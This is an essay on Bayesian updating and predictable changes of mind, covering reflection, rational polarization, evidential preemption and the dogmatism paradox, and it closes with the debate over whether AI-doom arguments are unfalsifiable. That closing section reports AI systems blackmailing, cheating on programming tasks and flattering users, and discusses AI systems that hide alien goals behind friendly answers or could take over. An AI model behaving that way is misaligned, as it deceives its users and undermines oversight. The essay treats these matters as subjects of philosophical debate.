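A patient waiting for a biopsy result can be in the same position. She has a lump with a 20% chance of being cancer. The laboratory reports 98% of harmless lumps and 5% of cancers as benign, so a report of "benign" would lower her probability of cancer from 20% to about 1.3%. The report is due tomorrow, but today her surgeon phones the laboratory and tells her that the result will be "benign". If she trusts him, she should lower her estimate to 1.3% at once. Tomorrow's report is strong evidence, but it won't change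 her estimate further because she has already taken it into account.

Another surgeon might tell her to expect a benign report only because most lumps are harmless. He is right to expect one, since its probability is 79%. But she already knew how common harmless lumps are, so his remark gives her no reason to change her estimate today, and tomorrow's report should change it as much as if he had said nothing. A third surgeon might have examined the tissue and be able to predict the laboratory's report correctly nine times in ten. The table shows how the patient's estimate changes in all three cases, assuming that the surgeon's prediction is evidence about the lump only because it is evidence of what the report will say.

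| Why the surgeon expects "benign" | Her probability of cancer today | After tomorrow's report |
|---|---|---|
| He phoned the laboratory | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| He examined the tissue | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Most lumps are harmless | 20% | 1.3% |

When the engineer says "I knew they would say it", she could be like any of these patients. Suppose, as before, that a failing dam has a 0.3 chance of drawing the chorus and a sound dam has a 0.9 chance. In March, a council clerk who has polled the town tells her that hundreds of cheerful letters are coming. Her probability that the dam is failing should drop from 50% to 25% in March, and she can then ignore the letters when they arrive in April. But she might instead stay at 50% in March because nobody has written yet, and stay there in April because the letters are no surprise. Both decisions feel reasonable, but together they mean that she never counts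 the town's opinion.

She can check by asking what she would have forecast if the clerk had told her no chorus was coming. On these figures, the answer is 88%. If she would have said 50% whether or not a chorus was coming, she either accepts the invariance claim or has left the town out of her estimate.

### Evidence she has had all along

Many forecasters can't point to a particular time when they considered how optimistic other people would be. Someone who has worked on dams for twenty years has always known that most of her colleagues are not worried about them, and she may be unable to say when, or whether, she took this into account in her forecast.

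The underlying difficulty is what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980. If someone is already certain of an observation O, then P(O) is 1 for her, and so are P(O|H) and P(O|not-H) for any hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her probability for H doesn't change. If this reasoning were complete, nothing we already know could be evidence for anything.

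Glymour's example was the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory of gravity. They had known this for decades when Einstein found in November 1915 that his new theory gave the right figure. Physicists took the result as strong evidence for the theory, though they had learned nothing new about Mercury.

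One proposed solution is to ask how probable the theory would have seemed to someone who did not know about the anomaly. That can be hard to answer, because Einstein wanted his theory to explain the anomaly and might have developed a different theory if he had never heard of it. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein's confidence should have risen because he learned something new, that his theory implied the figure.

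Both ideas can help the engineer. Suppose she reached 50% in two steps. About one dam in twenty of this type fails, which gives odds of 1 to 19. The seepage records are 19 times as likely for a failing dam as for a sound one, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. She has always known that the maintenance crew is relaxed about the dam, but she never included this in her forecast. When a colleague asks her about it, she estimates that the crew would be relaxed with probability 0.4 if the dam were failing and 0.8 if it were sound. The ratio is one half, so her forecast should be 33%, and should have been 33% all along, since nothing at the dam has changed.

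She could go wrong by counting the calm twice. If the figure of one in twenty comes from a list of dams whose crews were all relaxed, it already accounts for the calm, and she should not change her forecast because of it. She might also be tempted to choose likelihoods that keep her forecast at the 50% she is used to. It would be safer to have someone who doesn't know this crew's mood estimate how often crews at failing dams have been relaxed.

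### Disagreement that nobody has voiced

If the engineer should count letters she expects to receive, perhaps she should also count opinions that nobody will ever write down. Kelly raised this problem for conciliationism in 2005, pointing out that whether a dissenter actually exists can depend on accidents unrelated to who is right. If actual dissent matters, it is hard to see why dissent that an accident prevented should not matter too.

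In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* (2016), Barnett and Li develop an example that Kelly had sketched. A tyrant who can foresee people's beliefs executes the 1,000 people who would have come to accept a certain claim. The 1,000 survivors all reject it, but if they know what the tyrant did, their agreement should hardly reassure them. But for almost anything a person believes, an equally competent person could have believed the opposite. If that were enough to require suspending judgement, we could hold very few opinions.

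They answer by treating opinions as a sample. They imagine a warehouse of a million coins, each with a claim on one side and its denial on the other, and each somewhat more likely to land with the true side up. Flipping some of the coins is then a way to investigate the claim. If someone destroys every coin that is about to land on the denial, a careful investigator still counts those coins. But if a friend searches the warehouse for coins that landed on the denial and returns with a list of a hundred, the list is worthless as evidence, because she could have compiled it whether or not the claim was true.

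They conclude from this that a method of selecting opinions should not make either answer more likely than it would be from an arbitrary peer. The sample need not be random, so the hundred coins nearest the door will do if nobody has sorted them. Merely imagining a peer who disagrees breaks the rule because it can only produce disagreement.

Actual dissenters can fail it too. In another of Barnett and Li's cases, a student and a million others take a test, and each of them gets 90% of such questions right. She asks the teacher whether anybody gave the other answer to question 17, and the teacher lists a hundred people who did. If she is right, about 100,000 people gave the other answer, and if she is wrong, about 900,000 did. The teacher could have found a hundred names in either case, so the list has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she had instead asked the person at the next desk and found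 that he disagreed, his answer alone should have lowered her confidence from 90% to 50%.

This gives the engineer a good reason to ignore some choruses of optimists. A newspaper editor who went looking for reassuring letters could have filled a page with them whether or not the dam was safe.

It also distinguishes two ways she might expect dissent. If she can only imagine a critic, she doesn't need to change her estimate. But suppose she has worked for years with an equally good engineer, knows how he reads seepage records, and is sure he would put the risk at 10%, though he is away at sea and she can't reach him. She should move her estimate towards his now, as she would if he had told her. If she hasn't done so by the time he returns and gives his view, having expected it doesn't justify keeping her original estimate.

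Barnett and Li think that significant cases of merely possible disagreement are rare in real life. But an employer who gets rid of worried staff is a milder version of the tyrant in their example. If the dam's owner has dismissed every inspector who raised doubts, the remaining inspectors may all sincerely say that the dam will hold. The engineer should add the dismissed inspectors to the sample before she decides how much weight to give the remaining inspectors' agreement.

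### One's own later opinion

The engineer can often predict her own reaction as well. Suppose she is about to spend a month with cheerful relatives and expects to come home less worried about the dam. Should she be less worried already?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that seems to require it. According to his reflection principle, a person's present credence in a claim, on the supposition that her later credence will be r, should also be r:

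P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

It follows that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she thinks she might have later. The reflection principle resembles conservation of expected evidence, but it applies to her later credences however she comes to hold them, not only to those she would reach by updating correctly on what she learns.

Van Fraassen defended it with a betting argument. Suppose the engineer thinks today that the dam has a 50% chance of failing, and is certain that next month she will put the chance at 25%. Today she should be willing to pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the dam fails. Next month she should be willing to sell it for $25. If she makes both trades, she loses $25 whether or not the dam fails, and she can predict that loss today.

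There are clear exceptions, however, and *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds. In one, from Christensen, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not be 99% confident of this today. In another, from William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and give only a 10% probability to having eaten spaghetti, because she has it one night in ten. That is no reason to doubt what is on her plate now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that critics' examples of this sort mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn) adds a similar but backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

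Briggs keeps the reflection principle for people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. Anyone less certain should correct for the error they expect in their later credence. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and knows that he is eloquent enough to make her certain even if he is guessing. Today, her credence in heads, given that he will convince her of heads, should be only 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing.

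Briggs thinks the bets reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. The engineer who expects to sell her ticket at a loss has consistent beliefs today, but she expects to make a mistake next month, and her best protection is to arrange not to trade then. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that many of the examples need adjusting before they work against the principle, but accepts that a person can violate it without being incoherent.

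The engineer's month with her relatives can be worked out in the same way. Suppose a new measurement will arrive while she is away. It is equally likely to be good, which would justify a forecast of 30%, or bad, which would justify 70%. If it is good, she will go to 30%. If it is bad, there is an even chance that her relatives will talk her out of taking it seriously, and she will go to 30% anyway. She therefore has a 75% chance of coming home at 30%, and her expected later forecast is 40%. She should not move to 40% now. Two thirds of the cases in which she comes home at 30% follow a good measurement and one third follow a bad one, so today she should treat that future 30% as if it were

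(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 70%) ≈ 43%

The remaining case, in which she comes home at 70%, needs no correction. With the correction made, the average is 50% again.

So a forecaster who expects company to soothe her should give her future calm little or no weight. But people can abuse this exception. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery, and who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should not stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, though she may feel that she should, and Briggs seems right. If the scientist expects her later doubts to be a sound response to true evidence, she should already have them.

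A pessimist who says "if I spent a year among optimists, they would change my mind" could be describing the Sirens or the small university. Which one depends on whether the optimists would change his mind just as often if he were right. The same test applies to someone who expects to be persuaded by joining the worried. Briggs invents a university where the professors think people may choose what to believe, and a student who expects to leave it believing in God. The expected change is evidence that God exists if she thinks the university will teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it will corrupt her judgement. She may well expect some of both, and would then have to correct for the corruption.

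The engineer can guard against being swayed by writing down, before she leaves, which measurements would lower her forecast and by how much. If she comes home calm and none of those measurements has come in, she should go back to her earlier forecast.

### Expecting to be alarmed

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied this reasoning in the opposite direction, to people who will predictably become more worried. He had noticed that each time a company released a much better AI system, many people began to fear a catastrophe. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but those who had expected it should have been worried before they saw it.

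He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future system. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability of doom today should then be

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

Like the engineer waiting for her letters, she can predict which way her estimate will probably move, because she is 80% sure it will rise to 50%.

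She runs into trouble when she can't imagine her later reaction. From a distance, a scary smart system feels abstract, so she guesses that seeing one would raise her probability of doom only to 20%, which puts her present probability at 18%. If she would in fact go to 50%, her beliefs are inconsistent, and a bettor could exploit them. She would agree today that, if the system turns out to be scary smart, she will sell someone a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom. She expects to value that ticket at $20, but when the time comes she will value it at $50.

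Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a report that put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would arrive by then. Together these estimates imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

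He traces the mistake to a gap between what he believed and what he felt. When he first heard of AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him, but he could not picture the danger the way he could picture a city after a nuclear war. At the time, he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, but he now trusts that sign less. Young men who went to war may have known the trenches would be terrible and were still shocked by them. Similarly, everyone knows they will die, but a diagnosis can still change how a person lives.

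One of his own examples is less dramatic. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation too, even though, if asked a year earlier, he would have said he was very likely to see a simulation like this.

The engineer who counted her letters ran into limits on how far a credence can rise. These limits are severe for people who start very low. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of it ever reaching 0.2%. Or suppose a sceptic's credence is below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise his credence above 1%, it should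 already be above one in a thousand. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect later evidence to support their current beliefs, because they think those beliefs are true, so a sceptic who secretly expects to become more worried should ask why. There can be a good reason, as in an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, he will pass a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. He can be 80% sure that he will pass no sign and that his risk will then rise to 10%. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and likely to be safe, could expect to grow more worried in the same way. But the missing sign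 raises the man's risk by only two percentage points. If his estimate jumps to 50%, he has either learned something else or was wrong before.

The argument's main weakness is that it relies on the judgement of a later, more frightened self. Carlsmith admits that whether to trust that self is a matter of judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying can be sure that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not adopt that estimate at home. He trusts his own later reactions to AI more, because by then he will have seen more and will be closer to the AI itself. A sceptic could reply that an impressive machine frightens people whether or not it is dangerous. The GPT-6 example can't settle this, because it shows only that a person should not hold the 20% today and the 50% later. The 20% might still be the better judgement.

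Carlsmith also warns against taking the numbers too seriously. If someone puts the probability that the next president will be a potato at one in 10^50, and then at one in 10^40, the ten-billion-fold rise does not mean they have discovered anything. Some of Carlsmith's own estimates vary from day to day, perhaps because he can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. Such swings are hard to justify if they are predictable. A credence of 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and one of 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, so ten such round trips in a row should have a probability below half a percent. But he thinks people who find they were badly wrong should change their minds, even if their earlier selves would have thought the change almost impossible.

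The engineer can use this to question the chorus. Suppose a shopkeeper puts the risk of failure at 2%. She also says she would put it at 30% if the field below the dam turned to bog, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it will. Her own answers imply a risk of at least 12%. If many of the letter writers are like her, the chorus sounds calmer than its members' beliefs warrant.

### Predictable shifts and ambiguous evidence

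In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a predictable change of mind can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, by which he means that a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. Before reading books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker, he could tell that Piketty's would make him gloomier about the economic system and Pinker's more hopeful. Similarly, when he went to a liberal university and an old friend stayed in a conservative town, either of them could have predicted how their opinions about guns would diverge.

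His model uses a word puzzle. Haley sees a few letters with gaps, such as P?A?ET (which can form "planet"), and has seven seconds to decide whether they can form a word. A fair coin toss determines whether she gets a puzzle with a word (heads) or without one (tails). When there is a word, she finds it half the time. If she finds one, she knows the answer. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether there is none or whether she has missed something obvious.

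In the second case, on the standard Bayesian treatment, she learns only that she found no word, so she should lower her confidence that there is one to 1/3. Dorst thinks she may also be sensitive to whether the letters look like part of a word, without being sure she has read this clue correctly. In his simplified model, the letters look that way only if there is a word.

| What happens | Probability | Her credence in heads, standard view | Her credence in heads, Dorst's view |
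|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 58% |

Dorst's Haley is never less accurate than the standard Haley, and she is more accurate in the middle case. Yet she can predict that her credence in heads will rise on average from 50% to 58%. Dorst proves that this is possible only with ambiguity. If a rational person could always be certain what it was rational to think, any update she should expect to improve her decisions would satisfy the reflection principle.

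He also ran an experiment in which some participants got solvable puzzles when a coin landed heads and others when it landed tails. After four puzzles, the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7% and the second group's was 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns. The draws gave strong evidence in one direction and weak evidence in the other, but it was clear how to interpret them, and these participants' opinions diverged much less. So ambiguity does seem to push people's opinions in predictable directions, though the experiment can't show that those shifts were justified.

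Predicting an average rise of eight points is also much weaker than confidently predicting a large change. To get the stronger result, Dorst has Haley do many puzzles and then asks her whether more than half of the coins landed heads. She starts at 50% and can predict with great confidence that she will end up nearly certain that they did. This breaks his first standard for a rational update. Under that standard, if she could be 90% sure of ending at 90% or more, she should already be at 81% or more. He therefore adopts a weaker standard, which requires each step to improve her expected accuracy only on the questions she should care about. It also allows her to forget the letters of each puzzle before starting the next. He accepts that some readers will reject this weaker standard.

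*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* rejects even the first step, arguing that the ambiguity belongs in Haley's prior beliefs and not in the evidence. Before she starts, she could give a probability to every combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word. She would then know what to conclude from whatever she noticed, and the predictable shift would vanish. The paper adds that a clue present exactly when there is a word is hardly different from the word itself. Dorst would reply that she can't always tell what she noticed. He is surely right about people, but critics can then call the shift an understandable failing instead of a rational response.

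A commenter on the same essay tries to turn the shift into a sure profit. A bettor pays Haley 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. He also pays her now for a tails ticket that she will hand over after the puzzle. If she priced the tails ticket by her expected later credence in tails, it would cost him about 42 cents, so he would pay about 92 cents in total for a guaranteed dollar. But Haley can refuse, because today she thinks a tails ticket is worth 50 cents.

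She is more vulnerable to a patient bettor. Suppose after each of many puzzles she sells him a tails ticket at the price she then considers fair. On average, she will receive about 42 cents for a ticket that costs her 50. This does not contradict Dorst's proofs, because she doesn't lose every time and because the proofs concern choices between fixed options, not prices that change with her credence. But it gives her a reason to lower her later confidence. Dorst replies that when she looks at any particular coin, she will expect lowering it to make her less accurate.

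Other philosophers have taken predictable shifts as a sign that a theory is wrong. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* argues that a person who would like to believe she is popular can't get herself to believe it by setting up an inquiry that she expects to mostly favour that conclusion. This work inspired Dorst, but Salow uses the point to argue against the kind of uncertainty about one's own evidence that Dorst needs. *Updating for Externalists* likewise rejects a way of updating beliefs that would let people raise their confidence in a claim as high as they liked, whether or not it was true.

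Dorst's model ends with a version of the engineer's thought about her critics. Thomas does the same series of puzzles as Haley, except that his have a solution when the coin lands tails. He becomes almost certain that most of the coins landed tails. Haley sees that he disagrees but barely changes her opinion, since she predicted the disagreement from the start. She has a point, because Thomas would very probably have reached his opinion however the coins landed, but the same is true of her own. An onlooker who knew how the puzzles worked would give little weight to either opinion and stay near 50%, and it is hard to see why Haley should not treat her own opinion the same way.

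Dorst notes that Haley and Thomas could reduce but not eliminate their disagreement by telling each other which words they had found. A word Haley found proves that a particular coin landed heads, whatever anyone predicted about her. The engineer and her critics could likewise tell each other about the cracks, readings and repairs that each side has learned to notice.

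## Forecasts that warn about their own critics

The engineer could also predict what her critics will say. Suppose her report ends: "The town will tell you that this dam will hold. It won't." A week later, a reader who trusts her finds a page of letters in the newspaper saying the dam is safe. He may feel free to skip them because she told him they were coming, and he may even trust her more because she was right about them.

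A forecaster who warns about critics in advance is using evidential preemption, which means telling hearers that others will say the opposite so that the contrary claims carry less weight. The philosopher Begby, who named the practice, distinguishes it from an ordinary caveat in *Evidential Preemption* (2021). A geologist who adds "but other surveys disagree" may want her hearers to be less sure. A speaker who preempts wants them to stay just as sure, and suggests that the contrary evidence is misleading or that she has already taken it into account. In one of Begby's examples, the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama, and that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly said the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business.

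### Why trust seems to extend to the warning

Begby argues that a reader who is justified in believing the engineer about the dam must also be justified in assuming that she formed her view from a large and representative sample of the evidence. Her warning only reports how she assessed the part of that evidence her critics will bring up. So it seems that he can't accept the forecast without also accepting the warning.

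Begby adds an argument from probability. A reader who has heard the warning expects critics to disagree, and expected evidence should change the reader's mind less than surprising evidence. Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the predicted dissent may leave the reader's confidence unchanged when it arrives, but only because the reader should have lowered that confidence on hearing the warning.

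The argument from trust is more persuasive, but it doesn't account for degrees of trust. Suppose Smith is right about dams 90% of the time and Jones 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When both are asked whether a dam will hold, they will be right or wrong with the following probabilities.

| | Jones is right | Jones is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smith is right | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Smith is wrong | 7.5% | 2.5% |

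Smith and Jones disagree in 30% of cases, and Smith is right in three quarters of those. When they agree, he is right about 96% of the time. A hearer's 90% trust in Smith is the average across all cases. If Smith says "the dam will fail, but Jones will tell you it won't", he reveals that this is one of the harder cases, where they disagree. His warning should therefore lower her confidence in the forecast to 75%, even though her 90% trust in him was accurate.

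Smith might answer that he has studied Jones's arguments, so he is right more often when they disagree than the table suggests. If he has been right nine times out of ten even when Jones disagreed, the hearer can stay at 90%. But she needs evidence of that record, and the warning doesn't provide any.

### Which objections survive

In Butzer's simplest case, someone asks a stranger the time. The stranger says it is two o'clock and adds that other people may say four. The addition ought to make the listener less sure, because he had no reason to expect any dispute. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues similarly suggest that listeners may become suspicious when a speaker gives more reasons than a claim seems to need, because they infer that she expected disagreement.

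Begby answers that nobody has an obvious motive to mislead people about the time. He thinks preemption works best where everyone expects opponents to be partisan. Butzer therefore gives an example about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, in which a passer-by says that the decision was wrong but that others will call it correct. If the next passer-by calls it correct, trusting the first one more for having predicted this would be absurd. If a professor of constitutional law said the same thing, her listener might have good reason to ignore the patrons of a bar, but her expertise would provide that reason even if she had never mentioned them. Neither her expertise nor her warning would justify ignoring an equally eminent colleague.

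These cases seem right, and they fit the arithmetic. If Jones were as reliable as Smith, the hearer's confidence should fall to 50%.

Kelly has objected that preemption lets chance determine what people believe. Suppose two equally good experts each plan to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which of them a hearer meets first. If the warning works, she will believe whichever one she meets first. Begby concedes that preemption fails in this case. Butzer thinks the order is irrelevant, since a speaker can attempt the same thing afterwards by saying "others may have told you the opposite". Begby agrees that "he would say that, wouldn't he?" can have the same effect after the critic has spoken. Order makes no difference in the example of Smith and Jones either. The hearer should end up at 75% whichever of them she meets first, so if she ends up anywhere else because Smith spoke first,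 she has given Jones the wrong weight.

Begby's best case is a hearer who has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. He says she learns from Smith's warning that Jones is unreliable. Butzer replies that she also learns that an apparently sincere person disagrees with Smith, and that she should count this disagreement at once, though its effect may be small.

Each is right about a different kind of warning. If Smith says only that Jones will disagree, and the hearer would expect someone in Jones's job to be right 75% of the time, she should lower her confidence from 90% to 75%. But if Smith adds that Jones never read the seepage records, and she has good reason to believe him, Jones's opinion is perhaps no better than a coin toss, and she can stay at 90%. Smith has given her new information about Jones, which is ordinary evidence. Butzer sets aside warnings that discredit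 a source, so his conclusion that preemption has no force of its own doesn't cover this kind. If Smith calls Jones unreliable only because Jones disagrees with him, however, he has broken the Independence principle, and his hearer may adopt his circular reasoning without noticing.

A fulfilled prediction can still raise trust in the person who made it, if a less reliable person would probably have got it wrong. Suppose the engineer predicts that the owner's consultants will say that a new drain stopped the seepage. If well-informed engineers get such details right 80% of the time and poorly informed ones 20%, a reader who was 50% sure that she was well informed should be 80% sure once the prediction comes true. Predicting only that somebody will disagree takes no knowledge of dams, so being right about that should not make the reader any more confident in her.

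Predicting criticism accurately, even in detail, doesn't show that the critics are wrong. The seller of a worthless medicine can predict exactly what doctors will say about it.

### Echo chambers

A warning of this kind can protect a whole community's beliefs. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear opposing voices, from echo chambers, where insiders actively undermine those voices. Members of an echo chamber therefore come to depend too heavily on approved sources, and Nguyen compares this to cult indoctrination.

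Showing the town's letters to the engineer's readers can help if they live in a bubble, but it may make matters worse if they are in an echo chamber. Suppose one reader thinks the newspaper is right about local dangers 80% of the time, while another has heard so much about its bias that he thinks it is right only 40% of the time. Both give the dam a 50% chance of failing, and then the newspaper reports that it is safe. The first reader's estimate should fall to 20%, but the second's should rise to 60%. *Change my view* makes the general point that two fully rational Bayesians can respond differently to the same evidence if they trust its sources differently.

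The second reader distrusts the newspaper, so a report that the dam was about to fail should have reassured him and lowered his estimate to 40%. If he would instead have said "even the newspaper admits it now", he is reasoning like the witches' judges, and no report could have counted against the forecast.

Begby uses the term "epistemic grooming" for manipulation that exploits preemption to inoculate people against later evidence. But he also thinks preemptive warnings can guide people with limited time and knowledge through complicated evidence. A bank gives such a warning when it tells customers that fraudsters will phone them and claim to work for the bank. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, he goes further and suggests that building an echo chamber might be a person's best defence against systematic misinformation.

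Begby concludes that people can sometimes be justified in believing what an unreliable community has taught them. McKenna, reviewing Begby's book *Prejudice*, agrees that believers deserve some credit for following the evidence they have. But he thinks something is also wrong with a believer whose surroundings have given him mostly false beliefs on a subject. If the engineer is mistaken, a reader who trusted her on good grounds may have been reasonable at every step and still have sold his house needlessly.

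### The dogmatism paradox

A forecaster can also warn herself. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the problem in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it, with an answer, in his book *Thought* (1973). Applied to the dam, it runs:

1. I know that the dam will fail.
2. Any evidence that it will hold is therefore evidence for something false, so it is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
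4. So I can disregard any future evidence that the dam will hold.

The conclusion is plainly bad advice, though each step looks plausible. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. As long as the engineer knows that the dam will fail, she also knows that reassuring evidence would mislead her. But once such evidence arrives, she may no longer know that the dam will fail. If she doesn't, she also no longer knows that the evidence is misleading, so step 3 doesn't allow her to disregard it.

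The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose she is 98% sure that the dam will fail. A new survey has a 5% chance of calling the dam sound if it is going to fail and a 95% chance if it is sound. She can be 98.1% sure that the survey will either call the dam unsound or wrongly call it sound. That figure is high mainly because she expects an alarming result, so it does not justify ignoring a reassuring one. If the survey does call the dam sound, the probability that it is misleading is only 72%, so she should lower her forecast of failure from 98% to 72%.

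Harman's answer applies to evidence she has already received. Kripke noticed that a person could also decide, while she still has the knowledge, never to look at opposing evidence. A preemptive warning often works this way, by persuading people not to read opposing evidence. The best reply is that she is rarely certain enough to justify this. If reading the survey takes no time or effort and she expects to respond to it sensibly, it can't make her decisions worse on average, and it might prevent a serious mistake. She has a better reason not to look if she expects to be manipulated, as Ulysses did.

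The engineer can also have reasons to engage with her critics besides learning from them. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disputes Fantl's view that people should rarely engage with arguments they know to be misleading if they don't intend to change their minds. McCormick thinks that when false and possibly harmful beliefs are spreading, people have good reason to answer at least some of them. So the engineer could reply to the town's letters even if she were certain they were wrong.

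### When such a warning is legitimate

Suppose the engineer's report contains two warnings. The first is that the owner will publish a reassuring study by a consultant whose fee depends on keeping the dam open. The second is that people who don't understand dams will call this one safe.

Readers can check the consultant's contract without knowing anything about the concrete, so the evidence for the first warning is independent of the forecast. The evidence for the second might be too, if the engineer tested people's understanding separately. But if her only evidence that someone doesn't understand dams is that he thinks this one is safe, she is assuming that the dam is unsafe, which is what she was trying to prove.

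Readers can also ask whether the engineer would have given the same warning in the same form if she had found the dam sound. An honest engineer would say that nobody should rely on the consultant, even if she agreed with him. But she probably wouldn't have warned the public against ignorant optimists if she had been one herself. A warning that passes this test gives readers information about the critic, but it doesn't support the forecast. A reader who learns about the consultant's fee should ignore the study and keep his earlier estimate, rather than become more worried because the study appeared.

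A legitimate warning should also specify which critics or findings would count against the forecast. The engineer could promise to lower her forecast if the seepage halved by spring, or if two university engineers read the records and independently disagreed with her. If her warning covers everyone who might disagree, her readers have no way to discover that she is wrong.

A reader who has been fairly warned about who will disagree still doesn't know how good their arguments will be. Econlib, an economics website, recommends asking whether an article's evidence is stronger or weaker than one would have expected. Suppose the reader knows that a critic will publish a rebuttal. He thinks it has a 20% chance of being strong if the dam is going to fail and a 60% chance if the dam is sound. A strong rebuttal should lower his probability that the dam will fail from 50% to 25%, and a weak one should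 raise it to 67%, so he still has to read the rebuttal even if the engineer told him it was coming.

### The charge that AI doom is unfalsifiable

A forecaster can warn against unwelcome findings as well as unwelcome opinions. In November 2025, three founders of the AI company Mechanize made this part of their complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with goals foreign to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable". (This is Matthew Barnett, not the philosopher Zach Barnett.) They think a theory about how training shapes AI systems should make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence,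 though they don't demand evidence from a superintelligent system, which nobody has built. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect language models to be so easy to make friendly, and later claimed that their theory had allowed for such models all along.

The book warns readers in advance that a friendly chatbot's assurances are very weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to give them. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since he might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone.

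The comparison is weaker than it looks. A generous colleague and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies barely help us tell the two apart. We eat the cookies because poisoners are extremely rare. The example shows that a low starting probability matters, and Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that dangerous AI starts with one. Their warning also has independent grounds, because companies train chatbots to be friendly whether or not disaster is coming.

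It is harder to say which findings would count against them. They list bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as what their theory predicts. Counting bad behaviour while nearly ignoring good behaviour can be reasonable. Suppose a system with alien goals behaves well in 99% of tests and a system with decent goals in 99.9%. One bad result favours alien goals by 10 to 1, while one good result favours decent goals by only about 1.01 to 1. But the good results still count a little, and would add up over many independent tests.

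Barnett and colleagues also deny that the bad results favour alien goals. They think a theory of humanlike drives fits these results better, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter too. S.K. replies, in a line-by-line defence of the book called *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that some chatbots have fixated on spirals, which is hard to explain in human terms. S.K. adds that humanlike drives would not be very reassuring, since people have committed genocide.

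S.K. considers the objection that nobody catches chatbots plotting to kill everyone, and replies that no known model could yet survive on its own or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. This is a fair reply, but if the theory predicts the same behaviour as its rivals until AI systems are very powerful, the behaviour of weaker systems can't have made the theory more probable.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no decisive test in time because, they argue, engineers can try out their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues think there will be many systems in between. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If they are right, engineers will be able to learn from such systems' failures, and everyone else will be able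 to use the systems to test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. So part of the dispute over falsifiability is about how gradually AI will become powerful.

Several readers defended the book on other grounds. One argued that a risk can follow logically from what a future system will be able to do, so pointing out that nobody has observed it yet doesn't rebut the argument. The same reader complained that sceptics dismiss experiments as artificial when they do produce dangerous behaviour. A sceptic who plans to dismiss every such experiment is also rejecting evidence in advance.

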